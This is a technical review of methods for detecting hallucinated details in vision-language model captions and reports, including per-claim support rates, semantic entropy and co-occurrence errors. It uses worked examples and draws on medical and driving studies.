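How much a core-claim judge misses depends on where the errors are. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) compared the positions of invented and real objects in descriptions, adjusting for each description's length, and found that invented objects were concentrated towards the end. They suggest that descriptions match the image closely at first, and that mistakes then accumulate as the model builds on its own text.

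Hu and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in captions that six VLMs from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families wrote for 198 images. A language model split a detailed human description of each image into claims. A second model marked each claim as supported, contradicted or missing in the VLM's caption, and quoted the words it relied on. Hu and colleagues used these quotations to label each sentence of the caption as supported, contradicted or unmatched, then compared the four quarters of the caption.

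Contradictions were most common in the middle of the captions. Averaged over the six VLMs, with visual details and interactions weighted more heavily, the contradicted share was about 37% in the first quarter, 47% in the middle two and 39% in the last. The rise from the first quarter to the middle ranged from 6.5 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B to 21.6 for LLaVA-1.5. The last quarter differed from the first mainly in having more unmatched text, which rose from 10% to 28%, while supported text fell from 53% to 33%. In three of the six VLMs, the last quarter contained fewer contradictions than the first.

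The two groups counted different things, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2023 one. A human description seldom lists what is absent. If the last sentence of a caption mentions a lamp that isn't in the picture, and the description mentions no lamp, the method of Hu and colleagues should label that sentence unmatched, not contradicted. The unmatched category therefore mixes vague remarks, correct details that the description omits and probably some inventions, so the ends of captions could still contain many invented objects. The age of the models is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and was one of the three VLMs with fewer contradictions at the end.

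Both studies suggest that the opening of a caption is more reliable than what follows. The main subject usually comes first, so a core-claim judge can miss errors in the finer details that VLMs add later. A strict judge may separate two captions because of their vague endings, such as when one calls the atmosphere "calm" and the other calls it "cosy", even if neither contains an error.

Errors late in a caption may also be harder to detect by sampling. In *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-NeXT for very detailed descriptions of images from IIW-400, and human annotators labelled the objects in them as real or invented. The researchers then sampled 40 captions per image and counted how many mentioned each object. For objects mentioned after the 192nd token, neither this count nor the model's token probabilities could be used to tell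 invented objects from real ones.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to the VLM relying more on its own text and less on the image as the caption grows. Omission may also contribute, because objects that come late in a caption are often minor ones the VLM could have left out. A real lamp may therefore appear in only four of 40 captions, just like an invented one.

### One number for thirty details

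A whole-caption score also can't show which detail is wrong, and one uncertain detail barely changes it. If one of the 30 details in the earlier caption is an imaginary cat that the VLM includes in half of its captions, agreement on that detail is 0.5 instead of 0.9. The expected number of matching pairs among ten captions then falls from 1.9 to 1.1, which raises the entropy from about 2.03 to 2.16. Describing the image in 36 ordinary details instead of 30 would have about the same effect. If the program asked only whether there is a cat, the same change in agreement would raise the entropy of the answers from 0.21 to 0.69.

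As with short answers, the score doesn't depend on the delivered text, so it is just as high if the delivered caption leaves out the cat. This matters less for a short answer, whose correctness usually depends on one fact. Rejecting a caption because of its high score discards 29 correct details along with the wrong one. Lee and colleagues mention helping visually impaired people as a use for detailed captions, and these users would need to know which part to distrust.

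### Contrary evidence from long answers

Seifi and colleagues' comparison of twelve models is the strongest evidence against this account. On multi-sentence answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.72 and kernel language entropy 0.74, both well above chance. Ten samples formed 5.4 clusters on average, so the samples did not each land in a separate cluster.

Length alone did not shrink the clusters either. The researchers ran the MM-Vet questions twice, asking once for only the final answer and once for a detailed and thorough one. The short answers formed an average of 5.6 clusters, and the long ones 5.5.

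These results show that semantic entropy can work on long answers, but they may not extend to exhaustive captions. Each answer responded to a question or an instruction, which often gives the samples a shared main point. Ten explanations of a road sign can differ in detail and still agree on what the sign means. The judge was a language model that gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether one answer entails another. A strict judge would have put most of the multi-sentence answers in separate clusters, so the low number of clusters suggests that this one often compared only the main points.

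The correctness labels also suited a single score, because GPT-4o compared each whole answer with a reference and marked it right or wrong. Such a label would be much less useful for an exhaustive caption. If each of 30 claims independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, 79% of captions contain at least one error. Even a perfect ranking of captions by that label would mostly identify the few that are completely correct.

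The answers were also shorter than many detailed captions. Seifi and colleagues capped them at 170 tokens, while the average for Qwen3-VL-4B was 257. The cap was below the length at which Lee and colleagues could no longer detect invented details.

### Tests on detailed captions

A search of preprints found no direct test of whether semantic entropy over whole detailed captions identifies the ones with errors, though such a test may exist elsewhere. Ta and colleagues tested visual semantic entropy only on question-answering benchmarks. *UniVRSE* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies semantic entropy to medical reports, but splits each report into claims first. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) tests error detection on captions of 1,000 everyday photographs, but it scores each object word separately and doesn't list semantic entropy among the methods compared.

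*HIVE* (2026) measured the semantic entropy of captions containing hallucinations, which were given to VLMs as an aid to a later task, such as answering questions about the image. On every dataset tested, captions that led to correct predictions had higher semantic entropy than those that led to incorrect ones. This is a reason not to assume that high caption entropy predicts failure on a task that uses the caption, though it doesn't measure how well entropy finds errors in the captions themselves.

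In the closest test, Lee and colleagues used agreement among their 40 captions to score each object instead of the whole caption. They treated an object as more likely to be invented if fewer captions mentioned it. This score had an AUROC of 0.735, compared with 0.575 for the model's token probabilities. It was still a weak detector, since catching 95% of the invented objects would have meant flagging about 76% of the real ones. Asking the VLM about each object separately did better, with an AUROC of 0.814. The test didn't use semantic clusters, so it doesn't give an AUROC for semantic entropy. But it shows that sampled captions contain some information about which objects are invented, which a program can use if it scores the objects one at a time.

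## Checking a caption claim by claim

A program can score each claim in a caption separately instead of giving the whole caption one score. A claim is one checkable statement, such as "there is a dog on the left". The program splits the caption into claims and samples more captions of the same image. The share of sampled captions that agree with a claim is that claim's support rate. If a caption with 30 claims mentions a cat that isn't in the image, the claim about the cat gets its own score, which the other 29 claims don't affect.

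### Computing a support rate

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the VLM once at a low temperature and keep the caption.
2. Split the caption into claims.
3. Sample N more captions with the same image and prompt at a higher temperature.
4. For each claim and each sampled caption, ask an entailment judge whether the caption supports the claim, contradicts it or does not mention it.
5. Divide the number of supporting captions by N.

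If *s* captions support a claim, *c* contradict it and *u* do not mention it, the support rate is

$$r = \frac{s}{N}, \qquad N = s + c + u$$

The judge only has to decide whether the sampled caption entails the claim. Unlike bidirectional entailment, this test lets a caption support the claim no matter how much extra detail it contains.

The judge's usual labels fit the three cases fairly well, with "neutral" standing for "not mentioned". They fit less well when a caption is vague. Given the caption "An animal lies on the sofa", the claim "there is a dog on the sofa" is neutral, although the caption probably refers to the same dog.

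Unlike semantic entropy, the support rate depends on the delivered text. If the delivered caption mentions a cat and none of the ten samples do, that claim gets a support rate of zero, however well the samples agree with one another.

### Keeping attributes, counts and relations with their object

A language model usually splits the caption into claims. For medical reports, Liao and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to produce "atomic claims", each stating one finding that can be verified independently. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a paper on reducing hallucinations, measures errors in an object's existence, its attributes (including colour, shape and quantity) and its relations to other objects. Claims about everyday pictures fall into similar groups.

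Each claim has to include the object it describes. For example, the caption "Two brown dogs lie on a grey sofa" can be split into "there are two dogs", "the dogs are brown", "the dogs lie on a sofa" and "the sofa is grey". The claims "something is brown" and "something is grey" would be too vague, because a caption about grey dogs on a brown sofa would also support both. If the picture shows several dogs of different colours, the claim also has to specify which dog, as in "the dog on the left is brown".

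The judge's prompt should state whether a number in a claim means "at least" or "exactly". A sampled caption that mentions three dogs entails the claim "there are two dogs" if "two" means at least two, but contradicts it if "two" means exactly two.

Claims about an object's attributes and relations also depend on the object existing. If the dog is invented, "the dog is brown" is wrong as well, so counting wrong claims would count one mistake twice. The program can record which claims depend on which object and check the object first. FactSelfCheck, a method for text, keeps the parts of each fact together by storing them as a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as "dog, lies on, sofa".

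In *BetterCheck*, a study of driving scenes, Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) worried that producing such triples from images would be too slow for use in a vehicle. They instead asked the VLM for short sentences of the form "There are [object]", each meant to be a single claim. This makes splitting trivial, but it leaves out most attributes and relations and depends on the VLM following the instruction. One of their three models, MiniCPM-V, often put several objects in one sentence, for example a vehicle that was in the picture and a fire hydrant that was not. The researchers discarded sentences longer than 50 characters.

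### Details that most captions leave out

Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog on a sofa with one cushion and a small remote control on the armrest. The delivered caption is "A brown dog lies on a sofa with two cushions. There is a remote control on the armrest and a lamp behind the sofa." The count of cushions is wrong and the lamp is invented. Ten sampled captions might give these results:

| Claim | Correct? | Supported | Contradicted | Not mentioned | *s*/N | *s*/(*s* + *c*) |
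|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a dog on the sofa | Yes | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The dog is brown | Yes | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| There are two cushions on the sofa | No | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| There is a remote control on the armrest | Yes | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| There is a lamp behind the sofa | No | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The support rate *s*/N treats "not mentioned" as disagreement. A program that flags every claim below 0.5 catches both errors but also flags the real remote control. Lowering the cut-off doesn't help, because the remote control has a lower rate than the invented lamp.

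The last column counts only the captions that support or contradict the claim. This gives the remote control a high score, but it gives the lamp one too, and both scores are based on very few votes. A claim that two captions support gets the same score as one that all ten support. Adding one imaginary vote to each side, as in (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *c* + 2), makes the scores less extreme when votes are few. The dog then scores 0.92, the lamp 0.80 and the remote control 0.75, but the lamp still ranks above the remote control.

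Sampling more captions helps only slowly. If the VLM mentions the remote control in 20% of its captions, about 11% of ten-caption sets won't mention it at all. The program would have to sample 50 captions to expect ten that mention it.

The two formulas suit different claims. Captions rarely say that an object is absent, so they almost never contradict a claim that one exists, and *s*/(*s* + *c*) is nearly always 1. The main evidence against such a claim is that other captions don't mention the object, though this evidence is weak. Contradictions are much more common for colours, counts and positions, because a caption that describes the cushions may well give a different number. For an attribute, counting only the captions that mention it makes sense, as does reporting the number of votes next to the rate.

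The prompt also affects how much we can infer when a caption doesn't mention an object. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues told their models to mention all types of objects they could see, which makes an omission somewhat more informative than it is under "Describe this image".

Comparing whole sets of claims brings back the problem of omission. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested this kind of comparison on small text-only models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Its self-consistency method splits five sampled responses into claims, then divides the number of claims two responses share by the number of distinct claims across both. Two captions with five claims each, three of them shared, would have an agreement of 3/7 ≈ 0.43 even if every claim were true. The method's overall AUROC was 0.638, which is only a rough guide to what to expect from VLMs captioning images, because the models and tasks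 were different.

### Merging captions can keep an invented object

Sampled captions can also be combined into a better one. In *IC3*, Chan, Myers and colleagues (2023) sampled ten short captions of an image and had the language model GPT-3 combine them into one detailed sentence without access to the image. In the prompt, they warned GPT-3 that the captions might be wrong and asked it to identify anything uncertain.

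For one photograph of a bathroom, three of the ten captions mentioned a cat that wasn't there. The merged caption kept the cat, softened to "there may be a cat present". The other seven captions didn't mention a cat, so GPT-3 had no direct contradiction to act on. Chan and colleagues report that the "may" is sometimes missing in such cases. They also describe how disagreement about one object can put two in the merged caption. For example, if half of the captions mention a dog and half a cat, the merged caption may include both, although the picture shows one animal that the VLM can't identify.

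The cat would have had a support rate of 0.3, the same as the lamp above. Such a score is hard to act on, because merging aims to collect details that only some captions mention, and a strict cut-off would remove many correct details. People who compared merged captions with ordinary ones generally found the merged captions more helpful. For BLIP-2, the newest of the three captioning models tested, they saw no clear difference in correctness, preferring the merged caption 44% of the time and the ordinary one 43%.

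### Asking a question about each claim

The problem of omission largely disappears if the program asks the VLM about each claim instead of waiting for other captions to mention it. Farquhar and colleagues developed the procedure for biographies written by GPT-4:

1. Split the text into factual claims.
2. For each claim, have a language model write questions to which the claim could be the answer.
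3. Sample three new answers to each question from the original model.
4. Cluster these answers together with the original claim and compute the discrete semantic entropy.
5. Average the entropy over all the questions for the claim.

The test of this method used 150 claims about 21 people, each labelled true or false by hand. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also beat a version of that check in which GPT-4 first saw several sampled answers, but that version was slightly more accurate once more than 20% of the claims had been rejected.

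For a caption, the VLM receives the image with each question. In the sofa example, "What is on the armrest?" might produce "a remote control" nine times and "a phone" once, which gives an entropy of 0.325. "What is behind the sofa?" might produce "a wall" four times, "a window" three times and "a lamp" three times, which gives 1.09. With these invented answers, entropy distinguishes the remote control from the lamp, which the support rate could not do.

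Including the original claim among the answers, as Farquhar and colleagues do, connects the score to the delivered text. However, entropy doesn't show which answer disagrees with the rest. Suppose the claim is "two cushions". If all three new answers are "one", the clusters have three members and one member, and the entropy is 0.562. If two new answers are "two" and one is "one", the cluster sizes and entropy are the same. Yet none of the new answers support the claim in the first case, and two of the three do in the second. A program can distinguish these cases by also reporting the share of new answers that agree with the claim, which requires no further runs of the VLM.

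### Cost and the influence of the question

The support rate reuses the same sampled captions for every claim. Detailed descriptions from Qwen3-VL-4B average 14 claims and 257 tokens, so sampling ten more captions takes about 2,570 generated tokens. The judge then makes 140 decisions, one for each pair of claim and caption, although a capable language model could label all 14 claims against one caption in a single call.

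Asking one question per claim and sampling ten answers to each takes 140 runs of the VLM. The answers are short, so the VLM may generate less text in total than it would for ten captions, but it has to reprocess the image for each run unless the program stores the result. Clustering ten answers takes up to 90 calls to the judge per question, or 1,260 for the caption. Using three answers plus the claim, as in the biographies, reduces this to 42 runs and at most 168 calls. Farquhar and colleagues allow several questions per claim, which multiplies these figures. The language model also has to write the questions.

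The two methods have different biases. A sampled caption contains whatever the VLM describes, so the support rate tends to be higher for claims about prominent objects. A question directs the VLM to one detail, and its wording can influence the answer. "What colour is the lamp behind the sofa?" presupposes that there is a lamp. If there isn't one, the VLM might still answer "white" ten times, and the entropy would be zero. This can easily happen when the language model that writes the questions is given only the claim "the lamp is white".

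A broad question avoids suggesting the answer but may have several correct ones. "What is on the sofa?" could produce "a dog" and "a cushion", both true, so the entropy would be high even for a correct claim. A question about an object should therefore specify the place closely enough to leave one sensible answer. A yes-or-no question about whether the object is present is also possible, but it suggests the object by naming it. Questions about an object's attributes should come only after the object has passed its own check.

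Chan and colleagues raised a related objection to systems that build a caption by asking a VLM many questions. Such systems pick up noise from imperfect models and miss any detail they don't ask about. At 2023 prices, they put the cost of one such system at up to $0.27 per image, compared with about $0.01 for merging ten captions. Both figures are for writing captions, not checking them.

### Evidence from medical reports

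UniVRSE extends vision-amplified semantic entropy to whole reports, testing per-claim entropy on long VLM outputs. Liao and colleagues had three medical VLMs write reports on chest X-rays from CheXpertPlus (234 cases) and IU-Xray (590 cases). DeepSeek-V3 split each report into claims and wrote a question for each, with the claim as the expected answer. UniVRSE then applied the vision-amplified method to each question, contrasting the VLM's answers about the image with its answers about a noisy copy.

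The comparison included plain semantic entropy for each claim and *RadFlag* (2024), a method for radiology reports that uses a form of support rate. These are the AUROC values for single claims:

| VLM | Reports | RadFlag | Plain semantic entropy | UniVRSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | CheXpertPlus | 0.565 | 0.568 | 0.590 |
| MedGemma | IU-Xray | 0.561 | 0.578 | 0.631 |
| LLaVA-Med | CheXpertPlus | 0.557 | 0.602 | 0.625 |
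| LLaVA-Med | IU-Xray | 0.697 | 0.757 | 0.781 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | CheXpertPlus | 0.580 | 0.602 | 0.617 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | IU-Xray | 0.737 | 0.804 | 0.817 |

Entropy beat the support rate in all six rows, by 0.003 to 0.067, and the contrast with a noisy image added another 0.013 to 0.053. But all three methods were weak on CheXpertPlus. For MedGemma, plain semantic entropy scored 0.719 on short questions about radiology images, much better than on claims from reports. Splitting a report into claims makes it possible to use the method, but it may be less accurate than on short answers.

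It's unclear whether the table compares two ways of sampling. Liao and colleagues describe RadFlag as the share of sampled responses that agree with the original answer, but they don't specify whether those responses were new reports or answers to the questions about each claim. If they were answers, the table compares two formulas on similar samples and doesn't test whether asking questions is better than sampling whole reports.

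UniVRSE also computes entropy without including the original claim. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures uncertainty about the question rather than the correctness of a response. If a report places a shadow in the left lung and all ten answers place it in the right lung, plain entropy is zero, which indicates no uncertainty, while the support rate is zero out of ten and would flag the claim. Entropy did better overall, so such cases were probably too rare to decide the comparison.

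The original *RadFlag* experiments used a temperature of 0.1 for the delivered report, but 0.5 for one VLM's samples and 5.0 for another's. These sampling temperatures were chosen to produce reports that were varied but still coherent in style. At 5.0, the samples no longer reflect the model's own probabilities, so the support rates of the two VLMs aren't comparable. *RadFlag* can also flag a whole report if it contains more than a set number of flagged sentences. This favours short reports, because a long one has more sentences that could be flagged by mistake.

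### How the reports got their labels

Liao and colleagues needed a label for every claim, and the collections contain only reference reports. They created a measure called ALFA, which splits both the generated and the reference report into atomic facts and has DeepSeek-V3 compare them. A claim is "matched" if it agrees with the reference, "hallucinated" if the reference contradicts or fails to support it, and "extraneous" if it adds information that the reference doesn't mention. If a report has *n* claims, of which *m*, *h* and *e* fall into these groups, the three scores are

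$$\alpha_m = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \alpha_h = \frac{h}{n}, \qquad \alpha_e = \frac{e}{n}$$

A report with ten claims, of which five match, two are hallucinated and three are extraneous, scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

The boundary between "fails to support" and "doesn't mention" is vague, and many claims lie near it. For MedGemma on IU-Xray, 46% of claims were matched, 10% hallucinated and 44% extraneous. An extraneous claim may be a correct observation that the radiologist didn't write down, so it resembles the remote control in the sofa example.

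The published figures suggest that the detection test excluded extraneous claims. For LLaVA-Med on IU-Xray, 72% of all claims count as hallucinated. A method that ranks claims better than chance should have a lower share of hallucinations among the claims it is most certain about, but the reported average for that share is at least 89% for every method. Excluding extraneous claims would explain this, because 96% of the remaining claims are hallucinated. If so, the AUROC values leave out roughly half the claims of the other two VLMs.

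The researchers checked ALFA by hand on short answers to 100 questions about radiology images and 100 about pathology images. It was right on 99% of the radiology answers and 93% of the pathology answers. They did not report such a check for whole reports, where splitting and matching are harder. For HuatuoGPT-Vision, the three shares on each collection add up to about 105%. By definition they should add up to 100%, so at least some of the published label figures are wrong.

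### Sentence checks on driving scenes

*BetterCheck* applies the idea to driving, where invented and overlooked objects could both be dangerous. It adapts SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that checks each sentence of a text response against other responses to the same prompt. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues chose 500 images from 20 driving scenarios in the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings from vehicles in the United States. GPT-4o, LLaVA and MiniCPM-V each described every image three times.

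People marked each sentence as correct or incorrect. The VLM that wrote the captions then received each sentence with another caption of the same image and had to answer yes or no to whether that caption supported the sentence. A "no" could therefore mean that the caption contradicted the sentence or that it left out what the sentence described. With only two other captions per sentence, the support rate can take just three values, and the paper doesn't explain how it combined the two verdicts.

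For GPT-4o, the results treat a correct sentence as the positive class:

- Precision was 99.72%, meaning that almost every sentence the check accepted was correct.
- Recall was 91.43%, meaning that the check accepted this share of the correct sentences.
- Specificity was 40.91%, meaning that the check flagged this share of the wrong sentences.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient was about 0.075. It is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

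The high precision is mostly due to GPT-4o rather than the check, because 99.6% of its sentences were correct to begin with. The published percentages correspond to roughly these numbers for every 10,000 sentences:

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sentences | 9,103 | 853 | 9,956 |
| Wrong sentences | 26 | 18 | 44 |

Accepting every sentence would have given a precision of about 99.56%, so the check improved precision by less than 0.2 percentage points. It flagged 871 sentences, of which 853 (98%) were correct and 18 were wrong. A flagged sentence was still about five times as likely to be wrong as an average sentence.

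The correlation coefficient takes all four cells into account. Writing *A* and *B* for the accepted and flagged correct sentences, and *C* and *D* for the accepted and flagged wrong ones, it is

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{AD - BC}{\sqrt{(A+B)(C+D)(A+C)(B+D)}}$$

The table gives a coefficient of 0.076, which matches the published value apart from rounding. If half of the sentences had been wrong and the check had kept the same recall and specificity, the coefficient would have been 0.37 and the precision only 61%. The coefficient is therefore low both because the check is weak and because errors are rare.

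LLaVA's results show the same effect. Its check had a recall of 88.81% and a specificity of 25.09%, both worse than GPT-4o's, yet its coefficient was higher, at 0.138. LLaVA got 14.4% of its sentences wrong, many more than GPT-4o, so the numbers of correct and incorrect sentences were less unequal. It often invented fire hydrants and parking meters, and an invented object passes this kind of check if it appears in every caption. The figures for MiniCPM-V's check are identical to those for a different comparison earlier in the paper, probably because of a copying error.

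GPT-4o's specificity is also uncertain because the model made so few errors. The value of 40.91% equals 9 out of 22, or 18 out of 44, so it was probably calculated from a few dozen sentences at most. It also depends on human labels, and the annotators' agreement ranged from 50% to 80%, partly because they differed over whether a pickup truck was a car, a truck or a vehicle. When only one sentence in 230 is wrong, a few labeling errors could change the specificity considerably.

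The check also can't restore an object that the caption leaves out. GPT-4o's captions had a recall of 78% against the dataset's traffic labels, so they missed many of the labelled road users and signs. A program could look for objects that appear in the other two captions and are missing from the delivered one, but it would not find anything that all three leave out.

### The 2026 follow-up compared whole lists

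*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) tested another version on 1,000 daytime images from nuScenes, a driving dataset. LLaVA listed the traffic objects in each image five times. GPT-4o then judged whether each of the other four lists supported the first one as a whole. The program accepted the first list if the average verdict was above 0.5, meaning at least three of the four verdicts were "yes".

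Most responses were already lists of objects, so the researchers did not split them. Leaving them whole brings back the weakness of whole-caption comparison. The prompt asked LLaVA to repeat an object's name for every instance, so "car, car, red traffic light" and "car, red traffic light" differ because of a single car.

The check accepted only 62 of the 1,000 lists, and 57 of those were correct, a precision of 91.94%. Only 69% of all lists were correct, so full or nearly full agreement was informative, but it was rare. The check flagged 633 of the 690 correct lists, so recall was 8.26%. Specificity was 98.39%, but a check that flags nearly every list will also flag nearly every error. About 33% of the flagged lists were wrong, compared with 31% of all lists, so a flag barely helped identify errors. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, was 53.32%, compared with 50% for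 guessing.

The labels used for the check treat 69% of the responses as correct. In the main part of the paper, only 7.8% of LLaVA's responses matched the human annotations exactly, and any missing, extra or miscounted object counted as a hallucination. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Precision and recall would have been different under the stricter definition.

The two driving studies differ in their images, captioning models, checkers and number of samples, so they don't isolate the effect of splitting. Their results still fit the expectation that whole-list comparison rejects far more correct output. GPT-4o flagged about 9% of the correct sentences in its own captions in 2025, and 92% of LLaVA's correct lists in 2026.

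### Removing doubtful claims

Once each claim has a score, a program can delete the doubtful claims instead of rejecting the whole caption. It must also delete any claims that depend on them, since "the lamp is white" makes no sense without "there is a lamp".

Recent work adds statistical limits on the errors that remain. *IntroConformal* (2026) splits a VLM's response into a set of claims and keeps a subset $\hat{\mathcal C}$, chosen so that

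$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat{\mathcal C}|}\sum_{c\in\hat{\mathcal C}} L(c,I)\right] \le \alpha$$

Here $L(c,I)$ is 1 if the image *I* does not support claim *c* and 0 if it does, and the user chooses $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, at most 10% of the remaining claims should be unsupported on average. The bound applies to the average over many responses, so one caption may still contain several errors. Because an empty caption counts as having no errors, a filter could meet the target by deleting every claim. A useful comparison of filters therefore also reports how many claims remain.

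That number depends on how well the scores separate right claims from wrong ones. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that 87.8% of LLaVA-1.5's unfiltered responses contained errors, so its filter had to remove many claims. The filter had to remove fewer of LLaVA-1.5's claims when it used scores from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text fits an image, than when it used the VLM's internal scores. A filter based on support rates could use the same kind of guarantee, but in the sofa example it would have to delete the real remote control before the invented lamp.

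## Errors that appear in every sample

A score based on sampled answers can flag an error only if the answers vary, and some errors appear in every sample. In VLMs, the best-studied candidate is the co-occurrence hallucination, in which the model reports an absent object because that object usually appears with others that are present.

### Why more samples don't help

Chairs accompany tables so often in training data that a VLM can predict "chair" fairly well from the table alone. Zhou and colleagues describe this effect with a simplified two-object model, which scores the second object by adding the evidence for it to the evidence for the first. If the table contributes +3 and the empty floor beside it contributes −1, the total is +2 and the model reports a chair. Under their assumptions, the error rate for the second object falls if the two objects appear together less often in training.

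For a given image and prompt, a VLM has a fixed probability of answering "chair", and every sample is drawn from the same probabilities. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.97, ten samples will all give it 74% of the time, making the entropy zero. A correct answer with the same probability produces the same scores equally often, so sampling can't distinguish the wrong answer from the correct one.

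If a model gives probability 0.97 to a correct answer on one question and to a wrong answer on another, with only one alternative in each case, the entropy estimates for both approach 0.135 nats as the number of samples grows. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers both probabilities to 0.85, so the samples disagree more often whether the answer is correct or wrong.

In captions, an invented object can have a higher support rate than a real one, as the lamp did in the sofa example. A co-occurrence hallucination can also pass the cut-off for keeping a claim. If nine of ten sampled captions mention an absent chair and three mention a real fork on the table, a program that deletes claims with support rates below 0.5 keeps the chair and removes the fork.

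### Evidence that co-occurrence causes errors

Zhou and colleagues looked for the association in captions in 2023. For two objects *a* and *b*, they computed

$$\frac{|S(a)\cap S(b)|}{|S(a)|+|S(b)|}$$

where *S*(*a*) is the set of descriptions that mention *a*. If 400 descriptions mention a table, 300 mention a chair and 200 mention both, the value is 200/700 ≈ 0.29. A caption's co-occurrence score adds up these values for every pair made of an invented object and another object in the caption. Captions with hallucinations tended to have higher scores. However, the formula as printed gives zero to any caption without an invented object, so part of the difference would be automatic unless they scored those captions differently. Longer captions also contain more pairs, which raises the sum.

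POPE, a benchmark that Li and colleagues released in the same year, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there an apple in the image?" *EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its three ways of choosing absent objects. The random setting uses any absent object, the popular setting uses those most frequent in the whole dataset, and the adversarial setting uses those that most often appear with the objects in the image. Comparing results from the random and adversarial settings should show the effect of co-occurrence, but researchers often report only the average of all three. In *EAZY*'s tests, for example, LLaVA-1.5 answered 81% of questions correctly on average, which doesn't show how much worse it did in the adversarial setting.

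HalluScope, the benchmark in *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), makes this comparison directly, with about 3,000 images in each of two sets. For each image, a program selects one object that is present, one unrelated absent object and one absent object that usually accompanies what is there. It measures association by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two objects appear together with how often they would by chance:

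$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If 20% of images contain a table, 25% contain a chair and 15% contain both, the ratio is 0.15/(0.20 × 0.25) = 3 and the PMI is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The program adds up each candidate's PMI with all the objects in the picture and picks the highest-scoring candidate that is absent. For a picture of a baseball game, it picked a baseball cap, while the unrelated object was a statue.

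The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the set that draws its objects from the labels of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs:

| VLM | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Usual companion, absent | Question that presupposes the companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
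| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

InternVL3.5 wrongly said "yes" to 5.9% of the unrelated absent objects and 35.1% of the absent usual companions. For the other models, the error rate was 2.7 to 6.6 times as high for companions. A general tendency to say "yes" can't explain this gap, because the correct answer is "no" for both kinds of object. The second set, which takes its objects from an automatic detector, shows the same pattern.

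Some of the gap may have other causes. An object that often appears in similar pictures may look like something in this one, as a batting helmet looks like a cap. It is also more likely than a statue to be present but missed by the labelling program, so that a correct "yes" counts as an error. These problems probably don't explain a gap this large in all five models, but they make its exact size uncertain.

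Qiu, Hu and colleagues (*VALOR-EVAL*, 2024) applied the idea to captions, covering attributes and relations as well as objects. They looked for images that contain an object but lack the feature that most often goes with it, and had people annotate what each image shows. They report that current VLMs are susceptible to such images. The benchmark has only 211 images, 50 of which test the existence of objects.

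### Association and repetition

None of these results shows that a VLM invents the same object in every sample. POPE, HalluScope, Zhou and colleagues, and Qiu and colleagues all measure how errors relate to the contents of the picture. A model that wrongly says "yes" might do so with a probability of 0.97 or 0.55. Ten samples would usually all say "yes" at 0.97, but only about once in 400 tries at 0.55.

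Zhou and colleagues also measured the uncertainty of each object in a description by the negative logarithm of its token probability, and found invented objects mostly in the high-uncertainty range. This suggests that many invented objects will not recur in every sample, so sampling should catch them. The imaginary cat that Chan and colleagues found, for example, appeared in only three of ten bathroom captions.

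Che and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They built a test set of 200 COCO images for which LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contain invented objects. The descriptions mention 284 invented objects and 333 real ones in total. The uncertainty score of Zhou and colleagues classified 50.6% of these objects correctly, while labelling every object as real would have been right 54% of the time. A better threshold might have improved the score's accuracy. Che and colleagues also chose images that "consistently induce object hallucinations", which may have favoured confident errors. They don't report repeated sampling, so their results don't directly measure how often an invented object reappears across samples.

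The clearest measurement of repeated errors in VLMs comes from Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy (2025), in *FESTA*. They sampled answers to two-choice questions about the positions of objects, and found that the entropy of the answers often failed to detect errors because models repeated the same wrong answer with little or no variation. The study covered only spatial errors, so it doesn't show whether co-occurrence hallucinations also repeat. It is reasonable to infer from the mechanism that they do, and scattered examples support this, but the share that repeat is unknown.

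### Invented objects that survive heavy noise

If an invented object comes from learned associations rather than the pixels, it might remain in the description when the picture is barely visible. Che and colleagues tested this by adding increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to their 200 images and rerunning LLaVA-1.5. They called an invented object stable if it was still in the description after they added noise, and new if it appeared only then.

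After 300 steps of noise, which Che and colleagues say removes most of the visual information, 20% of the invented objects were stable. Of these stable objects, 43% (8.6% of all the invented objects) also survived their method of removing hallucinations, which deletes the parts of the encoded image that the model relies on most for the object. They attribute this 8.6% mainly to what the language model has learned from text, the 80% that noise removed to "visual bias", and the remaining 11.4% to other factors.

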